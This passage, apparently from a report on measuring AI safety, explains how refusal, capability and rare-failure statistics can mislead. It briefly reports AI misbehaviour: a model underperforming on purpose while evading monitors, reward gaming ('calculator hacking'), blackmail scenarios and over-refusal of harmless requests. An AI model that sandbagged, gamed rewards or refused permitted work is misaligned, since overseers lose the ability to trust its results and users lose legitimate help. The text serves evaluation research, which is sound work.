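Part of the disagreement may come from the safety tests. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked at each set of requests separately, the mathematics-trained Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one set and less safe on another. Results also depend on whether a test counts refusals or harmful answers. A model can respond to a dangerous question with safe general advice, which counts as a failure to refuse but not as a harmful answer. In the smallest model, which they also trained on general instructions, compliance rose during training while harmful answers fell. A drop in the refusal rate is therefore a reason to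 read the new answers and see how harmful they are.

### Why a safety score needs a quality score beside it

Judge models can also misclassify a loss of quality as a change in safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, where every answer is a single letter. Some of the models then answered the safety questions with single letters too. A reply of "B" contains no dangerous instructions, but the judge model, Llama Guard 3, marked many such replies as unsafe. Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on the science questions rose from 78% to 87%, and its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. Much of the increase in harmful answers may come from misclassified replies.

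Xu and colleagues found the opposite error in 2024. One of their pruning methods damaged a model so badly that it no longer wrote recognisable language. Its toxicity score fell almost to zero because the grading program detected nothing offensive in the output. The same study found that models became less accurate and more biased on multiple-choice questions as pruning increased, so a model could appear safer while getting worse.

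A quality score can reveal both mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that whenever developers report a model's safety, they also use another model to measure the perplexity of its replies to the safety questions. A very high perplexity suggests that the replies are broken. Repetitive nonsense can have a low perplexity, though, so developers should also read a sample of the replies, particularly when the safety score has changed sharply in either direction.

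## Is a higher-scoring model safer or more dangerous?

When a supplier replaces the model behind the hospital's summariser with a newer one that scores higher on every benchmark, the summaries will probably contain fewer wrong valve grades. But the developer also sells the new model to millions of other people. A few of them may want help breaking into hospital computers, and the new model is likely to be better at giving that help than the old one was.

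OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes a model that is safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic office settings. But Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

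Whether a higher-scoring model is safer depends on the harm. A more capable model does less harm by failing at useful tasks but more by succeeding at destructive ones. Other harms depend on a model's tendencies, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and it is hard to predict how those tendencies change as models improve.

### How *Safetywashing* measured the link

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled them so that each test had an average of 0 and the same spread.

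They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's 12 results to one capability score. The score is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models. Among the examples in the paper, it ranges from −7.56 for the small Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. It accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the results, because a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others.

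Finally, they reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant safer, then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark. The table shows some of these correlations.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
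| MT-Bench | Good replies in conversation, as graded by a judge model | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −0.81 |
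| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely, including MT-Bench (78.7% in the paper's notation). Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on safety, even though the same training also taught the model more about weapons.

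The negative correlations for WMDP are unsurprising because it consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and each right answer lowers the safety score. The sycophancy result is more informative, because more capable models agreed with users more, even though nothing in the scoring made that inevitable.

### Reading the correlations

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.815. A safety benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with capability therefore ranks models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low. With 26 models, a correlation must be above about 0.39 or below about −0.39 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the −0.31 for jailbreaks could be due to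 chance.

A benchmark can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Patients benefit if a model repeats fewer medical misconceptions, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that if such a benchmark measures something desirable, more capable models will probably have more of it. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that won't shrink as models become more capable.

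The higher safety scores may also have a cause other than capability. Developers who spend more on training may spend more on making their chat models safe too. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models. Capability still correlated with TruthfulQA scores (0.70) and sycophancy (−0.66), so chat training can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of formula can decide whether a benchmark tracks capability. Two common scores for calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show this. One is the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The other is the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that is right on a share a of the questions and always has confidence c, the version that Ren and colleagues analyse is

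Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the squared calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. A model with 95% accuracy and 80% confidence is badly calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the calibration error's correlation with accuracy was 0.201. A developer who used Brier scores to compare models' calibration would mostly be comparing their accuracy.

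A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model labels records of other AI systems' actions as safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with its MMLU score. A program that labelled every record "safe" would get a perfect score on this measure, even though the low correlation looks promising by the *Safetywashing* test.

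*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and found that many of the safety benchmarks that don't track capability had very low correlations with each other, except for three jailbreak tests. A model's good result on one of the others is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on the rest, and there may be no general quality of "safety" to measure once capability is set aside.

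### Newer models

Models' results on ordinary tests still mostly reflect their general capability. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in scores among recent leading models.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same subject, though some of those correlations were negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

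The benchmarks they examined included BBQ, which developers often report as their only test of bias. Many of its questions, like Rath and Maliakkal's taxi example, leave out the information needed to answer them. A model might choose the stereotyped answer because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias, so a higher score may only mean that the model reads more carefully.

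Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A hospital that chose the model with the highest refusal rate might get one that refuses to answer a doctor's question about a fatal dose. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both kinds of request, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

Test format also matters, since free-text tests graded by a judge model tended to rank models alike even when they covered different subjects. This could explain part of the pattern in *Safetywashing*, where jailbreak tests use free text and many of the benchmarks that tracked capability have fixed answers. But it can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench tracked capability even though it uses free text and a judge model.

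The most direct follow-up is by Wang and colleagues, who measured capability by averaging rescaled MMLU and GPQA scores. They compared capability with three kinds of behaviour in about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, and then with two of the three in about 40 models.

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, first set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 | not repeated |
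| Avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

More capable models were better at the job, but they weren't consistently safer or less safe. The differences between the two sets could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues had seen earlier that small samples can mislead. Seven models seemed to show a strong trade-off between two safety tests (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

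In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which scores models on refusing harmful requests, models from different developers differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 and Mistral Large scored 0.17. This suggests that a developer's choices matter a good deal, although the study can't show which ones. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 for DeepSeek V3.2, which doesn't.

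*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate what a model would do from what it can do. The researchers gave each model a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, and warned it about the consequences of using the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the researchers added pressure such as a deadline. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding name, although the warning was the same.

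General capability was largely unrelated to whether a model chose to use a harmful tool. Capability still affects the danger, because a model willing to use such a tool can do more damage once it is capable enough not to need a simulated one.

### Tests in which a high score is the warning

Accuracy normally counts in a model's favour. On a test of dangerous knowledge, developers treat a high score as a reason for stronger safeguards.

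The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about problems in laboratory experiments. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. Guessing at random would succeed about once in a thousand tries on a question with ten statements. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 got 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which got 52.0%, more than any expert who had taken the test.

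OpenAI used this test and three others to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. It compared the scores with thresholds based on human experts. The last two columns differ only in how they treat refusals.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
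| Published lab protocols, free text | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols, free text | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

How refusals are scored determines the result of the third test. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 right answers. The difference is the 16 questions that Astra declined or only partly answered. Ordinary scoring treats these cautious responses the same as not knowing the answer.

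Counting every refusal as a right answer gives an upper limit, since Astra might not have known all 16 answers. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out. That would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. This method becomes unreliable when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on another SecureBio test, and the few it answered may have been unusually easy or hard.

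After the adjustment, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat it as having "High" biological and chemical capability. On the harder tests for the "Critical" level, Astra stayed below all four thresholds.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better prompts, further training, more time or different software around the model might produce a higher score. Developers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

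Small errors can hide a model's ability. In one set of tasks, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted a program with the wrong indentation, which a person working with the model could fix in seconds.

Repeated attempts matter even more. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

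1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty, if the attempts are independent. A hospital that uses a model to write summaries needs each one to be right the first time, so the success rate on a single attempt is what matters. Someone trying to break into a computer can keep trying and can see when an attempt has worked. ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, reflects this by giving a model credit for what it achieves across five attempts. Repetition helps less with a laboratory procedure, where checking each suggestion may take weeks.

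A flaw in the test can also lower the score. In an evaluation that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra was given five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but OpenAI didn't tell Astra that. Picking one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, yet Astra scored 0.0%. Perhaps it chose several candidates, or none, so the score probably has more to do with how it answered than with its knowledge of biology.

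A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being noticed, the monitors failed to detect it. Because Astra was following instructions, this test doesn't show that it hides its abilities in ordinary evaluations.

To interpret a low score, a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found developers' reports weak on this point. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, proposes that researchers always report the model version and the elicitation method.

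### Why a high score is weak evidence of practical danger

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, carry out the steps by hand, and notice when something has gone wrong. A test question describes the problem for the model and often lists the possible answers. As Chandak and colleagues showed with ordinary exams, a model can often pick the right answer from a list for a problem it couldn't solve without one. Astra's results also depended on the format and the material. It passed both tests with listed answers once refusals counted as correct, but only one of the two free-text tests.

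Experts may doubt that even an answer with full marks would work in practice. SecureBio tested whether a version of Astra without the usual refusals could design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' safety screening. The model gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit, but expert reviewers had concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability and weren't sure it would work. Trials that measure whether a model helps people do laboratory work can address this doubt more directly.

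Developers still rely heavily on question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. According to Epoch AI, the main advantage of these question sets is that people can compare the results over time and between companies.

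Cybersecurity tests are closer to real harm, because a program that breaks into software during a test may also work outside it. A model can still raise its score by recalling published flaws. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, but on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version. It also found two previously unknown flaws, which is much stronger evidence of danger than the perfect score.

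### Reporting capability and compliance separately

Two very different models can get the same score on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model that knows half the answers and never refuses gets 50%, and so does one that knows all the answers and refuses half the time. The second is far more dangerous if someone finds a way around its refusals.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test each model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test estimates what the model could do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights. The second measures how often the protected model complies with dangerous requests, including when users try to trick it. They found that companies rarely did both, and recommend requiring them to disclose the results to approved government bodies.

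FAR.AI, the research organisation that made the proposal, illustrates it with four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead measured accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which are harmless enough that models usually answer them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

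| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look the same on accuracy, while o1 and the two weaker models look the same on compliance. FAR.AI set thresholds of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. By these thresholds, GPT-4o was a serious concern because it exceeded both. It might be safe to offer o1 through a controlled service, as long as OpenAI kept its weights secure. The two weaker models might be safe even with wider access.

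FAR.AI calls the thresholds arbitrary and says the exercise is not a formal safety evaluation. With an accuracy threshold of 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have joined o1 in the group that needs secure weights.

A model can score very differently with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had tested on cybersecurity, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the version with safeguards, performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect cybersecurity work and pass it to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score therefore describes what customers get while the classifiers work. Someone who stole the weights would have capabilities closer to those measured in Mythos 5.

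Compliance can be hard to count because a model may refuse and help in the same reply. On one protein design task, GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every run, but SecureBio gave some of the runs credit. The model would decline, offer a safer alternative, and then describe methods that also answered the original request. A phrase-matching program like Kadadekar's would probably have recorded a refusal rate of 100%.

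## What can a test score say about rare failures?

Suppose the hospital runs its summariser on 1,000 test records, and doctors find no invented drug allergies in the summaries. The observed failure rate is zero, and the standard-error formula for accuracy also gives zero, as if the result were exact. The test limits how common the fault can be, but it can't show that the fault never occurs.

### The rule of three

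If each summary has probability p of containing the fault, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests show no fault is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when n tests produce no failures. The table applies this rule to a service with 10 million uses a day.

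| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

So 1,000 clean tests are still compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the company would need 30 million clean tests, equal to three days of real use.

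The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, warns that it can overstate their frequency. The 95% confidence level is also a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other levels, and at 99% the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

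Another guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to a judge model. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p/2)^n, and the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Tests drawn from real use

The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real requests. Suppose 1% of requests are in a language that the test leaves out, and the model fails on all of them. The model would still pass every test case, but the service would produce 100,000 failures a day, more than three times the bound.

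One way to meet this assumption is to take the tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the researchers compared these counts with how the new model actually behaved.

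The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they usually did better when a rate had changed by half or more.

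Even a perfectly representative sample is limited in size, so it can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the upper bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without misbehaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that this kind of simulation becomes less informative as failures get rarer.

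### Errors that add up over many steps

A failure rate that is tolerable for one reply can be far too high for an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as searching files and sending messages. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 = 0.37.

To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of 99.99% per step. On these assumptions, with a 1% error rate per step, the chance of a correct answer after 5,000 steps would be about 1 in 10^22. This is much worse than "random", which is how a speaker at a Google event described it when comparing these errors to compound interest (Fortune, 2025).

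But these assumptions are pessimistic. An agent can notice a failed search and try again. If it fixes nine in ten mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads its instructions may get many steps wrong in one task and none in the next. For the same average error rate, this leaves more tasks without mistakes. A developer therefore has to measure success on whole tasks rather than multiply the success rates of the steps.

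### Accuracy and consistency in AI agents

An agent's accuracy on whole tasks still doesn't show whether it would succeed again on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. If s is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its outcome consistency is

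(2s − 1)².

The score for each task is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 60%. One always solves the same 60% of tasks, so its users can learn which tasks to give it. The other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so it would solve a given task five times in a row only 8% of the time. The second agent is much harder to use safely, but accuracy doesn't show this difference.

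Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little. Their reliability score combines consistency, robustness (for example, whether rewording the instructions lowers accuracy), and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Consistency was among the parts that improved least, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

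Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists this study's scores, which range from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy, 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability, and 0.55 to 0.87 for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. This is possible because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on that task. The least consistent agent is right about half the time, which leaves the most room for mixed results. Consistency could therefore stay flat even as agents go from reliably failing to reliably succeeding.

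The size of the gap also depends on the scale. A rise from 0.69 to 0.87 is only 0.18 in absolute terms, but it cuts the distance from a perfect score by more than half. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability may not be improving slowly in absolute terms. On a straight-line projection, it would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that very high accuracy would make reliability matter less, but they estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999%.

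These tests are far too small to confirm such figures. If an agent broke no rules on the 26 customer-service tasks, its true rate of violations could still be about 11%. Running each task five times doesn't help much, because it adds no new kinds of customer or request.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A test with no failures can still provide information about how likely a model is to fail. The same model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies or, for a reply with fixed wording, from the model's token probabilities.

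Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers try to forecast how high these will be among many more requests than they have tested. They convert each probability p to a score,

score = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. At the top end, the points often lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer requests. A straight line here means that ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold.

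In this invented example, it shrinks by a third each time. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests, and the rest are forecasts.

| Requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1.7% |

Each request in the test would be very unlikely to produce a failure, but someone who sent a million requests would probably find one that produced a failure about once every 60 times it was sent.

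Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, from 100 to 1,000 requests, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

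Some forecasts missed by a lot. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors matter little because the probabilities were tiny. In absolute terms, the average error was below 0.02.

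These tests mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular dangerous sentence, which is much lower than the probability that it would give a dangerous answer of any kind. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

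The danger can also be high when each request is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If a million independent requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Like the rule of three, the method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the two distributions differ, as they will if attackers adapt their requests to the model. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from 1,000 tests to 10 million daily uses means forecasting four orders beyond it. The line depends on only ten scores, so a different sample of requests can give quite a different forecast.

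Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only about eight times as many messages as the test.

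They explain that such a forecast fails if the most dangerous requests are of a kind too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the ordinary requests, and no analysis of their scores can reveal the dangerous ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model could learn to get lower risk scores without becoming safer.

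*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful reply without extrapolating. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more often, and then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. This method needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

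### How common each request is

Risk depends on how often a situation arises, how often the model fails in it, and how much harm follows, so even an exact failure rate doesn't measure risk on its own. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (79%) relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

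Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results "observed frequencies" instead of probabilities, since they describe one set of prompts. They add that perplexity isn't a probability of harm. For example, if a harmful text of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 5, the model's probability of writing exactly that text is 1/5^100, or about 1 in 10^70. Harm could still be likely, because a huge number of other texts would do the same harm, and the perplexity of one text doesn't include their probabilities.

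To bring benchmark results closer to real use, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and frequencies from WildChat. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Haiku.

| Kind of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests of all kinds |
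|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

(A shorter table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. Multiplying the factors printed there gives 9,000 and 1,500 per million. The figures above follow the paper's full results.)

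The model's refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by only about four percentage points, but it would let through nearly ten times as many requests for sexual content as for violence because people ask for sexual content more often.

The weighting can also change which model looks better. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its safety filters set to block nothing, refused 82.8% of all the benchmark's requests, and Llama 3 8B refused 70.9%. But Llama refused more of the sexual requests. If we add up the four kinds of request in the table, Gemini would let through about 19,700 per million requests and Llama about 13,700.

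These totals are rough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical, and the calculation assumes that a model refuses everyday requests as often as it refuses those in the benchmark. The calculation also counts an explicit story and a plan for an attack as equally bad.

### How much harm each failure does

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, each weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks has the same expected harm, 0.01, as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. These weights make the worst violation only four times as bad as the mildest, which seems too little if the worst is a deleted database and the mildest is a small overcharge. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, partly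 because averages can hide rare disasters.

Yu and colleagues combined frequency and severity in a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated total harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Its estimated harm per conversation was lower, at about 0.34 on the researchers' scale compared with 0.52 for Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation, while a health authority might care more about the total. Both figures depend on guesses about how often teenagers have such conversations, and on a judge model that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 responses.

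The same review also estimates harm in money, using copyright as an example. Its hypothetical service has 1,000 users a day who each send ten requests, or about 3.6 million requests a year.

| Step | Factor | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that try to get around the model's refusals | 0.01 | 36,000 |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.006 | 216 |
| Successes that lead to a lawsuit | 0.002 | 0.43 |
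| Cost of each lawsuit | $31,591 | about $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten, or half of one, and report a liability of around $10,000. They present this as an illustration of the method, not a forecast. Three of the inputs are weak.

The 1% is the share of WildChat requests that used well-known jailbreak prompts for any purpose. Nobody knows how many of them were about copyright. If one in twenty were, the estimate would fall to about $700. But the 1% leaves out people who simply ask for a copyrighted text.

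The 0.2% comes from dividing the 3,944 federal copyright lawsuits filed in a year by about 2 million takedown notices (requests to remove material from the internet). A chatbot's reply to one user is much less visible than a page on a website, so it may be less likely to lead to a lawsuit. But a single lawsuit could cover thousands of replies.

The $31,591 is an average of 202 court awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest awards. Expected loss depends on the ordinary average, which is higher. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected liability rises from $14,000 to roughly $175,000 a year. At 0.43 lawsuits a year, the service would face no lawsuits in about two years out of three, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

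## Do test scores carry over to real use?

Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot on its website to help people decide whether they need to see a doctor, and the developer cites high scores on medical exams. An exam question already contains the relevant facts, but a visitor to the website has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. A few research teams have measured both models' test scores and what happens when people use the same models or have to accept their work.

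### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the conditions they had considered.

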